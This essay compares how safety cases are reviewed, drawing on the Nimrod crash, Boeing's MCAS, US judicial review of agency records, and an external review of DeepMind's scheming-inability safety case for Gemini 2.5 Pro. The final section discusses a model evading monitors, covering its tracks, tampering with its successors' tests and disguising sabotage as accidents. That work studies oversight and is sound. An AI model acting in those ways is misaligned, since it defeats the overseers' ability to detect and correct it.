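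The ministry, however, could not tell from QinetiQ's signature how much the company's staff had read. A record of the reviewer's work would have been as useful here as a record of the writers' work. A one-page record of QinetiQ's review would have shown that it had read no documents and asked no questions.

A written record can also preserve a bad answer to a warning. In 1998 a team of air force inspectors reported that the Nimrod force was trying to keep up its activity with far fewer people and fewer working aircraft. Notes of a meeting that September show that officials dismissed the inspectors' concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave could quote those notes a decade later in a chapter of his review called *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*. The notes did not help anyone at the time, but a reviewer who found them in 2004 would have seen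 that the ministry had responded to a safety warning by criticising its tone.

Haddon-Cave found all this without the powers of a statutory public inquiry. He worked in ministry premises with some staff on loan from the ministry, according to the London Review of Books, and still criticised senior officers by name. But he got access to the facts after 14 people had died, and a reviewer who asks similar questions before an accident may get less cooperation.

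His findings also show the risk of reviewing process alone. One general fault he found in military safety cases was that audits tended to look at process rather than substance. He noted that a former railway inspector had made the same complaint to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors chased "paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Such an auditor might have approved the Nimrod safety case, because BAE Systems had delivered its reports, the parties had held their meetings and an independent adviser had signed. The auditor would have found the problem only by reading entries in the reports, such as H73.

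### How Boeing changed MCAS

The 737 MAX has different engines from earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which affected how the aircraft handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier models. MCAS pushes the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without a command from the pilots.

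Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. It later modified the software to also counter the nose's tendency to rise at low speed when the wing meets the air at a steep angle. Air pushes less on the tail at low speed, so MCAS had to be able to move the stabiliser further. The modified software could also act when the aircraft was flying slowly near the ground, where the crew had less time and height to recover from a mistake. Both crashes happened within about twelve minutes of take-off.

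After the crashes, the FAA, the American regulator, set up an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. The panel published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Its chair, Christopher Hart, wrote that MCAS had evolved from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". He asked whether poor communication had contributed to the failure to deal with the consequences.

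Two kinds of document largely served as a safety case for MCAS. A functional hazard assessment lists the ways a function could go wrong and how serious each would be. A system safety assessment then explains why the design keeps the serious failures sufficiently unlikely. The panel found that Boeing had not consistently updated either document as MCAS changed. A reader of the older analysis would therefore have judged the risks of a milder system than the one Boeing built.

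The version of MCAS that went into service relied on a single sensor to measure the angle at which the wing met the air. It could also reset itself and push the nose down again. FAA (2021) lists these as the first two safety issues in its conclusions about the redesigned aircraft. The assumption about pilots was especially important because a faulty sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly until the crew recognised the problem and stopped it.

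Boeing had evidence that pilots might take too long to respond when MCAS activated in error. According to the September 2020 report on the 737 MAX by the US House of Representatives transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to such an activation in a 2012 simulator test and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing did not share this result with the FAA.

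The panel was more favourable to the FAA and Boeing on whether they had followed the rules. Under American regulations, a manufacturer that changes an existing design may leave the unaffected parts under older standards, and some of the standards for the 737 MAX dated from 1967. The panel concluded that the certifiers had followed this procedure, which worked for individual changes but did not adequately address how multiple changes might interact or how pilots would cope. A compliance review could therefore have ended with a pass even though the procedure was inadequate.

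### Who at the FAA knew

The FAA delegates part of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, who approve parts of a design on its behalf while the manufacturer continues to pay them. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about how MCAS worked, and was too little involved, to assess properly how Boeing proposed to certify it. The panel also found "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who were acting for the FAA. Insurance Journal (2019) reports the panel's finding that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design.

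These problems could reinforce one another. A regulator that delegates most of its work normally keeps the parts that seem new or dangerous. The FAA needed an accurate description of MCAS to recognize it as one of those parts, and much of its information came from Boeing. If a description made the function seem minor, the FAA was more likely to leave its review to Boeing's employees and less likely to discover that the description was out of date.

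According to the House committee, minutes of a Boeing meeting in 2013 record a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing function. Staff feared that calling it new might lead to more certification and training work. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA, who was the person best placed to raise the matter with the agency, agreed with the plan. These minutes are the kind of process record a reviewer would most want to see, because they show how the company decided what to tell its regulator and why.

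Two groups at the FAA also received different information about the change to MCAS. One group judged whether the aircraft met airworthiness standards, and the other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much training pilots needed. In an agreement with the Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Aircraft Evaluation Group about the conditions in which MCAS could operate. The agreement also acknowledges that other Boeing employees had told airworthiness officials about the wider range of conditions. Without this information, the Aircraft Evaluation Group let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

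Press reports in 2019 differed on how much to blame Boeing. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported a finding that the company had withheld key information from pilots and regulators. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) said more mildly that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators. Hart's letter only raises the possibility that communication was inadequate. The evidence for deliberate concealment comes mainly from the House committee and the Justice Department, which had seen internal messages. The difference between concealment and oversight matters for a process review because a better reporting form might correct an oversight but would not stop someone who intended to mislead the regulator.

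### Unused access and missing access

The Nimrod's reviewers had BAE Systems' reports and were entitled to ask questions about them, but they did not use this access. The FAA lacked some information about MCAS, and the gap was difficult for it to notice. As the certifying authority, it could have asked Boeing for the latest hazard analysis, but an official who believed that MCAS was still a minor function had little reason to do so. Nobody could request the results of a simulator test without some sign that the test had taken place.

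The two cases partly overlap. BAE Systems hid the extent of the unfinished work, so the Nimrod's reviewers also lacked information, although they could have corrected this by reading the documents. Some FAA officials had information that could have helped their colleagues. The two problems still need different remedies, because the ministry needed to make sure that its reviewers read the documents, while the FAA needed to learn about changes without first having to suspect them.

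A developer can solve part of the second problem by sending its reviewer a dated list of every change to a system since the last safety assessment, noting which documents it updated for each change. For MCAS, the list would have shown that the software now worked at low speed. If that entry included no new hazard analysis, the FAA would have had reason to ask why. An AI company could send a similar list when it gives a model new tools after testers have finished.

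The accuracy of a list written by the developer depends on the developer's honesty, so a reviewer also needs some access to internal files. The panel that examined the 737 MAX had this access and spent two weeks intensively reviewing certification documents and data held by Boeing. To answer the panel's questions, Boeing took people away from the work of returning the aircraft to service. The panel's 29 members met in person for only four weeks in total, and they described their findings as limited by the time and information available. They still identified the main weaknesses in how the FAA had assessed MCAS, though after two crashes they had the advantage of knowing which system to examine.

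### Responses and reforms

BAE Systems first responded publicly to the Nimrod review by saying that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* records. QinetiQ asked for time to digest the report. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), dated the day after the review came out, accepted full responsibility for failings in how the company had applied its own procedures and apologised "unreservedly". Haddon-Cave had called BAE Systems "a company in denial" throughout his investigation, according to a newspaper report copied in News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*. The defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, also apologised, in the Ministry of Defence's *MOD responds to publication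 of Nimrod review* (2009).

In December 2009 Ainsworth told Parliament that the government would create a military aviation authority, as the UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records. Haddon-Cave had called for an independent one. He also wanted the armed forces to write their own safety cases, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. These were to be called "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe, and kept short and "document-lite", which reflects the familiar worry that records become paperwork. In his 2017 speech, however, he said that the workings of a good safety case should be visible, like the pipes on the outside of the Pompidou Centre in Paris.

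The Military Aviation Authority's current *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* follows part of this advice. It makes the operator, who understands the system, responsible for identifying and managing risks, but it keeps the name "safety case". Separate Ministry of Defence guidance, *SMP11. Hazard Log*, asks projects to keep an auditable record of what they decided, when and why. If a team accepts a hazard, it must document the justification. A team that wanted to rate H73 "Tolerable" today would have to explain in writing why it could accept hot pipes near fuel, and a reviewer could check that explanation against the aircraft's design.

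These reforms have had limited success. The Military Aviation Authority admits in the same manual that safety cases are too often collections of evidence with no coherent argument connecting it. Its audits found a poor understanding of how to develop a robust safety case, especially when the ministry was buying new equipment. The Authority commissioned research into the problem, which led to a report in October 2016, ten years after the loss of XV230.

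After the Lion Air crash of October 2018, the FAA first ordered new instructions for pilots. It grounded the 737 MAX in the United States on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, and later appointed independent specialists to evaluate the redesigned software. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA assess each design change for its effect on the whole aircraft, including the crew. It also recommended that the FAA consider making its system of delegation less bureaucratic, because the procedures might be stifling communication that the agency needed. More records would be a poor remedy if engineers had to go through several layers of approval before they could speak to the FAA.

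The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs, including details of any system that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. It also gives the FAA a say over which employees may act on its behalf and penalizes managers who interfere with their work. The duty to disclose addresses the FAA's lack of access, because manufacturers must now tell it about a system like MCAS even if it doesn't know to ask. But a manufacturer could comply by sending thousands of pages. If the FAA had too few specialists to read them, it would be in much the same position as QinetiQ, which had a description of the danger in its files that nobody had read.

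## How American courts review the record of technical decisions

American judges regularly review technical decisions by federal agencies, such as how much lead petrol can contain or how to account for the environmental effects of nuclear fuel. People harmed by such a decision can usually challenge it in court. Few judges are chemists or engineers, and Congress gave the decision to the agency, but the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires judges to set aside a decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". Over several decades, judges have worked out which documents to read when applying this standard and how closely to examine them.

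### The reasons given at the time

The basic rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility company bought its preferred shares while the Commission, which regulates American financial markets, was considering their plans to reorganise it. The Commission refused to let them exchange these shares for stock in the new company, as other shareholders could. It conceded that the managers had acted honestly and paid a fair price, but believed that courts had long forbidden people in positions of trust to trade this way. The Supreme Court found that courts had imposed no such ban.

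The Commission's lawyers then argued that the agency's long experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule. The Court accepted that this might have justified the order, but the Commission had not given that reason when it made the order. A court must judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time. The justices explained that Congress had entrusted this kind of judgement to the Commission alone, so a court that supplied a better reason would be taking over the Commission's job. Courts are less strict with other bodies. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) points out that the Court regularly upholds Acts of Congress for reasons Congress never stated, and that an appeal court may affirm a judgment that rests on the wrong reason.

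Justice Hugo Black dissented, complaining that the ruling would only make the Commission "use more words". He was partly right, since the Commission "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and won when the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1947.

In the Supreme Court case *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), residents and conservation groups challenged a plan to run a six-lane motorway through a park in Memphis. Federal law allowed funding for such a road only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. Successive Secretaries of Transportation had approved the route and the design without explaining why they thought no such alternative existed. After the challengers sued, the government produced affidavits defending the decision, and the lower courts relied on them.

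The Supreme Court dismissed the affidavits as "post hoc" rationalisations. It sent the case back for a review of the full administrative record, meaning the material the Secretary had before him when he decided. If the record did not show his reasons, the lower court could question the officials involved or accept a new written explanation, which the court would have to view critically because it was written after the decision.

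### Bazelon and Leventhal on leaded petrol

In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages, because it judged that lead from car exhausts posed "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, especially children. Manufacturers of lead additives sued. People also absorb lead from food and old paint, so no single study could isolate the effect of exhaust fumes. The record ran to more than 10,000 pages, and the judges admitted that a reader could find support in it for almost any conclusion. A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, first struck down the rule by two to one. The full court then upheld it by five to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

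In his majority opinion, Judge Skelly Wright examined the scientific evidence in detail. One study had found more lead in the blood of women who lived 3.7 metres from a busy road than in women who lived at least 38 metres away. The industry pointed to a second neighbourhood, where women 33 metres from a road had no more lead in their blood than women 457 metres away. Wright replied that the lead in the air fell by more than 60% within the first 30 metres, so no difference should have been expected between two groups who both lived beyond that distance. He thought judges had to understand both the evidence that an agency used and the evidence that it discarded, without becoming a "superagency".

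Chief Judge David Bazelon voted with Wright but disliked this kind of analysis. He wrote that review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" was "dangerously unreliable". The first three judges had also studied the evidence, and the majority had accused the EPA of "clear errors of judgment". Bazelon thought courts would do more good by insisting on a decision-making process that produced reasons scientists and the public could examine.

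Bazelon also criticized the EPA's process. The record did not clearly disclose when the agency had received each piece of information or when the public could comment on it, so the court had to reconstruct the sequence by "inference and surmise". He would ordinarily have sent the case back for this reason alone, but he excused the flaw because the court itself had given the EPA only 30 days to reach a final decision.

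Judge Harold Leventhal, who also voted with Wright, read Bazelon as proposing that courts stop reviewing the substance of decisions whenever the subject was difficult. He argued that judges already learned the technical background they needed for patent cases, and could learn enough here to tell whether the agency had acted rationally. He thought the first three judges had erred by substituting their own scientific judgement for the agency's, not because the science was beyond them. Leventhal wrote "Better no judicial review at all than a charade", because a judge who approved a decision without understanding it would give it undeserved authority.

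Bazelon and Leventhal disagreed less than their language suggests. Bazelon accepted that a court could strike down an irrational scientific decision, and Leventhal accepted that judges must uphold rational decisions they dislike. They disagreed about where a reviewer without expertise should put most of the effort. The vote gives Bazelon some support, since four of the nine judges who considered the same record found the evidence too weak. The Nimrod safety case is better evidence for Leventhal, because QinetiQ signed reports it had not read, which is the sort of charade he described.

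The EPA published three versions of its health analysis in under two years, so any outsider could compare them and see how the argument had changed. After comments on the first version, the agency stopped trying to identify the exact amount of airborne lead that endangers health and argued instead that exhaust fumes added significantly to people's total exposure to lead. But the third version came out on the same day as the final rule, and the dissenting judges thought the EPA had not given the public a proper chance to comment.

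### The limits that the Supreme Court set

The Supreme Court rejected Bazelon's approach in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), unanimously reversing a D.C. Circuit decision that had struck down a rule on the environmental impact of the nuclear fuel cycle. Beatson's *A British View of Vermont Yankee* quotes Justice William Rehnquist's opinion that the choice of procedures was "basically to be left within the discretion of the agencies". An article published by the D.C. Bar describes the ruling as a veto of Bazelon's method, which would have let courts impose extra procedures on agencies, such as cross-examination.

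Judges could still demand good reasons from agencies. In State Farm (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed an agency's decision to scrap a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seatbelts in cars. The agency doubted that automatic belts would work, because drivers could detach them, but it had not explained why it did not simply require airbags. The Court held that this was arbitrary. Midpage, a legal research service, summarises the test as requiring an agency to examine the relevant data and offer a rational connection between the facts and its choice.

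This test draws more on Leventhal than on Bazelon, because a judge has to understand some of the engineering to notice that an obvious option is missing. A court can fault an agency for ignoring airbags, but it cannot order the agency to hold a debate about them unless a law requires one.

### The census question

In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau had recommended using existing government records instead, because it expected the question to discourage some noncitizens from responding. States, cities and campaign groups sued, and the Supreme Court decided the case in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019).

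The government's first administrative record contained the Justice Department's request and the Bureau's analysis, which fitted Ross's account. Shortly afterwards, Ross added a memo disclosing that he had begun considering the question in early 2017 and that his department had asked the Justice Department whether it would make the request. The challengers argued that the record must be incomplete. A judge ordered the government to complete it, and the two sides agreed to add more than 12,000 pages.

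The emails and other papers in those pages showed that Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question but thought it was his job to "find the best rationale". The director first sought a request for the data from the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Justice Department, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed interest only after Ross personally contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff then contributed heavily to the letter that requested the data, and the Justice Department declined to talk with the Census Bureau about other ways of getting it.

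Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the main opinion and was the only justice to agree with all of it. He and four conservative colleagues held that Ross had weighed the evidence reasonably and explained his choice. He and the four liberal justices held that the only reason Ross gave "seems to have been contrived", and they sent the decision back. In effect, the decision passed a merits review but failed a process review. Roberts objected to the mismatch between the whole story and the official explanation, not to any single step. He thought it quite proper for new officials to arrive with a policy in mind and look for legal support, as they often do.

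Gavoor and Platt (2020) show that this result followed from the earlier dispute over what belonged in the record. The trial judge held that the added pages alone proved that the stated reason was a pretext. Without Ross's memo, the challengers might have had too little evidence to get those pages, just as the FAA could not ask Boeing for a simulator test it did not know about.

### Why courts usually leave deliberations alone

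Judges rarely look this far into how officials made up their minds. If an agency explained its decision at the time, a court may investigate its officials' "mental processes" only after "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". *Going Beyond*, in the National Law Review, reports that every federal appeals court recognises this exception, but that the overwhelming majority of courts have declined to use it to look beyond the record. Even in the census case, the Supreme Court blocked the questioning of Ross. It also said that the trial judge had allowed lawyers to question other officials too early, although the pages later added to the record largely justified that decision.

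The protection exists partly because judges and officials belong to separate branches of government. The Supreme Court described inquiries into official motives as "a substantial intrusion" into another branch's work. It added that officials routinely have unstated political reasons as well as their stated ones, and that the unstated reasons do not make a decision unlawful. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, feared that the census ruling would weaken the protection. He argued that opponents can easily accuse officials of bad motives, and that courts that accept such accusations on thin evidence would face endless demands for internal documents. The protection is also meant to keep staff candid.

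An administrative record contains the evidence and the reasons but, unlike a process record, usually leaves out the drafts and internal objections that a process reviewer would most want to see. Courts can manage without these partly because outsiders criticize a proposed regulation before it takes effect. The EPA took comments on its first lead proposal for a total of 120 days and held public hearings in three cities, then took comments on its revised proposal for another 60 days. A safety case for an unreleased AI model seldom gets this kind of outside criticism. Internal challenge may be the only critical review it receives, so a reviewer loses more than a judge does when the drafts are missing.

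### Lessons for the review of safety cases

A reviewer of a safety case can apply the rule against later justification too, but for a different reason. No legislature has entrusted AI developers with decisions about acceptable risk, so the division of power behind *Chenery* has no equivalent here. Timing still matters because an argument written after a release cannot have influenced the decision. If the argument is sound, a merits reviewer should accept that the model is safe enough, but a process reviewer should conclude that the company reached that result by luck.

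The census case suggests that a reviewer should compare a company's stated reason for a release with the sequence of events. A company does nothing wrong by wanting to launch a model, just as Ross was free to want the citizenship question. The reviewer should look for signs that the evidence could have changed the decision. Developer B wrote its safety case after management had fixed the launch date, so that document would be a poor guide to why the company released its model.

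Reviewers of safety cases should not defer to developers as judges defer to agencies. Courts presume that officials acted properly, whereas Buhl and colleagues want a safety case's reviewer to start by assuming that the system is unsafe. Bazelon's modesty suits some reviewers better than others. A company director or a journalist may do best to focus on who challenged the argument and how, but a specialist in testing AI models can judge the tests directly. *Vermont Yankee* does not restrict private reviewers, who can say that a developer should have appointed a red team even though no law required one.

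A voluntary reviewer has far less power than a court. The trial judge in the census case ordered the government to complete its record, let lawyers question officials under oath, and barred the citizenship question until the department corrected its legal errors. The Supreme Court ruled on 27 June 2019, when the census forms were almost due at the printer, and the government dropped the question two weeks later. An outside reviewer cannot force a developer to hand over missing documents, or stop a release after finding the developer's explanation equally unconvincing. If a developer supplies a neat file like the Commerce Department's first one, the reviewer can ask whether there is more, but may have to accept the answer.

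## A review of Google DeepMind's safety case from published documents

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, dated April 2026, reviews Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind's researchers had set out the safety case in a May 2025 paper on tests for dangerous abilities. The reviewers could not require the company to hand over documents, and worked almost entirely from published ones. They found serious weaknesses in the argument but could not establish whether DeepMind had used it in any decision.

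### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, whatever its aims, could not cause severe harm by scheming inside the company. It did not try to prove that the model had the right aims, which would have been much harder.

DeepMind first claimed that a model with bad aims would need two abilities to cause severe harm: situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant details of its own deployment, and stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. DeepMind thought the model would need only basic situational awareness. Its stealth, however, would have to match that of the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. DeepMind then claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two abilities, which would be enough to rule out the harm if a model needs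 both.

For the first step, DeepMind relied on other researchers' papers and on its own reasoning about how a model might sabotage code, sabotage research or steer people's decisions. For the second, it used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes some of them. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and must resolve as many tickets as it can. Breaking the rules saves time, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. In a situational awareness test called "max tokens", a setting limits how much the model can write at once, and the model must notice the limit and change the setting to finish its task. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven situational awareness tests and one of four stealth tests, performing about as well as the Gemini 2.5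 models.

### How the reviewers worked

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had not worked on safety cases before. DeepMind clarified what it meant by its main claim before the project began and was able to comment on a draft near the end. The review worked from published documents, whereas reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports have worked with internal papers.

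The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and examining safety cases that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, developed with John Rushby. The method aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. The reviewers also followed Leveson's suggestion to counter confirmation bias by trying to show that the model was not safe to deploy.

Each reviewer began by reading the safety case alone and writing down doubts, so that nobody's first impression would influence the others. They already saw that the case was incomplete, and the more experienced readers spotted more problems. At the end of the project, the team reread these notes and found several points they had never developed. One was that DeepMind had tested whether the model could scheme but not how inclined it was to do so.

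The reviewers then checked the scope of the main claim. In a diagram in its paper, DeepMind states that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but in the text it discusses only harm through scheming and describes the model more cautiously as "almost certainly incapable". The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broader wording deliberately, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm of any kind.

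Next, the reviewers worked out their own risk pathways, or ways a model used inside Google could cause severe harm. In one, an engineer lets a coding agent change how a cloud service handles its traffic. A colleague approves the change because the summary is plausible and the automated checks pass. Under normal variations in load, the new settings set off a chain of failures that reaches payment processors, airlines and hospitals. The agent needs neither stealth nor situational awareness for this to happen, so even if Gemini lacked both, as DeepMind claimed, DeepMind could still be wrong that Gemini could not cause severe harm.

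Two members of the team looked for defeaters, each examining every step in one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work. Their published list contains 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already noted ten of them in its own paper, including that models can act faster than their overseers and that it had tested very few people for comparison. DeepMind had evidently looked for some flaws itself, and much of the disagreement was about whether the case could stand with those flaws unresolved.

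The reviewers weighed the test results by comparing likelihoods, as in the earlier red-team example, but used verbal ratings because numerical probabilities would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests depended on the model realising that it had to edit a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as only about three distinct tests. They rated the results as moderate support for the claim that the model does not reliably do what these tests measure, and weak support for the claim that it lacks basic situational awareness in deployment. They thought only two of the five stealth tests provided much useful evidence: one in which the model must cover its tracks and one in which it must evade a monitoring system. The two people who did this work found it a good discipline but did not find the ratings directly useful.

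Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. A counter-case does not have to show that the system will cause harm. In one, the team criticized DeepMind's reliance on human oversight, which the company had described only in general terms. A model can produce more work than people have time to check, and people tend to trust automated systems too much.

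Another counter-case concerned the limits of testing. The reviewers note that safety engineers often have to show that the probability of a dangerous failure is around one in a billion, and that nobody can do this by observing a system's behaviour alone. Under a standard statistical rule, if a system passes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing a rate of one in a billion would therefore take about three billion trials without a failure. By the same rule, a model that fails a task 50 times in a row might still succeed in up to about 6% of attempts.

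### Whether severe harm requires exceptional stealth

DeepMind's requirement of top human-level stealth depends on the premise that employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. If they can, a model under the same oversight might do so too, without being unusually good at hiding. The reviewers looked for counterexamples and found two clear ones.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the British economy alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, someone changed a powerful system and the ordinary controls failed, without anyone needing to hide anything.

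CrowdStrike is a stronger example than Knight Capital, whose losses fall short of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. The reviewers set that threshold at $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident, because DeepMind had not said exactly how much harm counts as severe.

DeepMind could reply that both were accidents and that its argument was about deliberate, covert harm. It would then need the narrower premise that employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm on purpose. But a model trying to cause an outage could submit a change that looked like an honest mistake, and CrowdStrike's update suggests that one such change may be enough. The reviewers also briefly mention Société Générale, a French bank that lost €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader concealed unauthorised bets. His case is closer to scheming because he acted deliberately,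 but he also had to deceive his employer for months. This suggests that a schemer needs some stealth, though perhaps less than DeepMind supposed.

The defeater undermines only part of the safety case. DeepMind can still argue that severe harm requires situational awareness, even if it requires little stealth, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro has too little situational awareness. But the conclusion then depends entirely on the situational awareness tests, which the reviewers considered weak evidence about real deployments. An employee could also supply the missing awareness by giving the model sensitive documents or too many permissions. The reviewers therefore recommended that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both abilities, so that the conclusion would still hold if DeepMind were wrong about one of them.

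### Findings from the text and missing records

The reviewers could make these criticisms without internal information from DeepMind, and they could also check the sources it cited. One paper that DeepMind cited to show that severe harm requires situational awareness also describes alignment failures that do not require it. DeepMind labelled its support for the premise about employees "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy.

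For other questions, they lacked the necessary records.

| Question | What DeepMind had published | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the safety case inform the release decision? | Ambiguous statements in several documents | A note of what the decision-makers read and why they approved the release |
| Had DeepMind looked for all the ways the system could cause harm? | A narrative account of three kinds of sabotage | A hazard analysis with causes, consequences and severity |
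| How strong did the evidence have to be? | No assessment | A criticality assessment, which rates how serious a failure would be and how rigorous the safety work must therefore be |
| Why were the remaining doubts acceptable? | A list of doubts and a statement that the case would hold in the near future | An estimate of each remaining risk, with reasons for accepting it |
| Which system did the case cover? | Test results for the model and a reference to "internal deployment" | A description of the model's tools, permissions, users and overseers |

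DeepMind may have had some of these records and kept them private, as the reviewers acknowledged about the hazard analysis and similar engineering documents. Where they could, the reviewers wrote their own substitutes. They modeled the deployed system as eleven components, including its memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers, and noted that DeepMind had tested only one, the language model. They also assessed criticality by asking how severe the harm could be, how many people or systems it could reach and how easily someone could stop it. They judged criticality to be high, although this depended partly on whether "internal deployment" meant the AI laboratory or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. These substitutes helped the reviewers judge the argument but did not show what DeepMind itself had considered.

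### Whether the safety case informed the release

In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that a corporate governance body would review safety cases and that a model would become generally available only if that body approved. The scheming safety case may not have had a formal role in this procedure, which concerned risks from "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any of these levels, although it had passed a lower, early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. DeepMind's rules may therefore not have required a safety case for the model. The scheming safety case was also about internal use, and according to SiliconANGLE (2025), DeepMind extended safety case reviews to large internal rollouts only in September 2025.

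The dates are also inconclusive. Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in late March without a safety report, some weeks before DeepMind published the safety case. DeepMind could have written the argument before March and published it later. It could also have used the argument only when deciding on a wider release, since it had labelled the March version experimental. The model card from June cites the safety case but leaves its role unclear. A dated draft and a list of the documents that the decision-makers received would probably settle the matter quickly.

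Later documents suggest that DeepMind used the argument but gave it limited weight. DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its misalignment thresholds "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and does not link them to explicit criteria for accepting risk. Two months later, DeepMind repeated the scheming argument for Gemini 3 Pro and described the tests as an additional way to assess the risk. The results therefore played some part in that assessment, but DeepMind had not committed to a score that would have stopped the release.

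The Gemini 3 Pro report has one sentence on the approval of the launch, which went through "Google's internal decision making processes". Google (2026) has since identified the Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind as the body that approves model releases. Outsiders now know which body makes the decision, but not what its members read about scheming or whether any of them objected. The reviewers worked from the September version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 3.1, published ten days before the date on the review, has a section on governance and a new "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, a tracked level triggers assessment and mitigation before a model reaches a critical one.

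### Testing the product and checking the company

Safety engineers distinguish product assurance, which is evidence about the system itself, from process assurance, which is evidence about how people build, test and change it. Organisational assurance covers the company's management and safety culture. DeepMind's safety case relied almost entirely on test results, which are product assurance. In their last counter-case, Barrett and colleagues argue that test results alone cannot justify deploying a system capable of causing severe harm.

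They describe four ways in which good results could mislead. A company might test one version of a model and deploy another. The tests might have faults, or a model might have tampered with them, since a model in internal use can help write the code for its successors' tests. Managers might later weaken oversight to save money. Staff might lack the necessary skills or be afraid to report problems.

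The Gemini 3 Pro report supports the concern about versions. DeepMind tested "a similar earlier version" of the model for stealth and situational awareness, and stated that the final version showed no material change in capability. To apply the test scores to the released model, a reader has to trust that comparison, and so needs to know how DeepMind tracks changes between versions.

The same report refers to five stealth tests in one place and four in another, and gives the result out of four. The four tests it names do not include "decision sabotage", in which a model tries to steer people's decisions without being caught. According to Barrett and colleagues, models succeeded 35–56% of the time in DeepMind's earlier results for this test. DeepMind may have had a good reason to leave it out, and the reviewers thought it measured persuasion more than stealth. Outsiders cannot learn the reason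 from the remaining scores, but would learn it from a list of planned and dropped tests.

However, the counter-case has a weakness because it applies to systems capable of causing severe harm, and DeepMind's argument was that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not one of them. A developer with a tiny model that fails every test and has no access to tools should not have to prove that its managers have a good safety culture. DeepMind could say something similar about Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only if its tests were reliable and covered the version in use, so it would still need process assurance on those two points. Evidence about managers and culture matters less for whether the model could scheme in May 2025 than for whether anybody at DeepMind would notice and act when a later model could.

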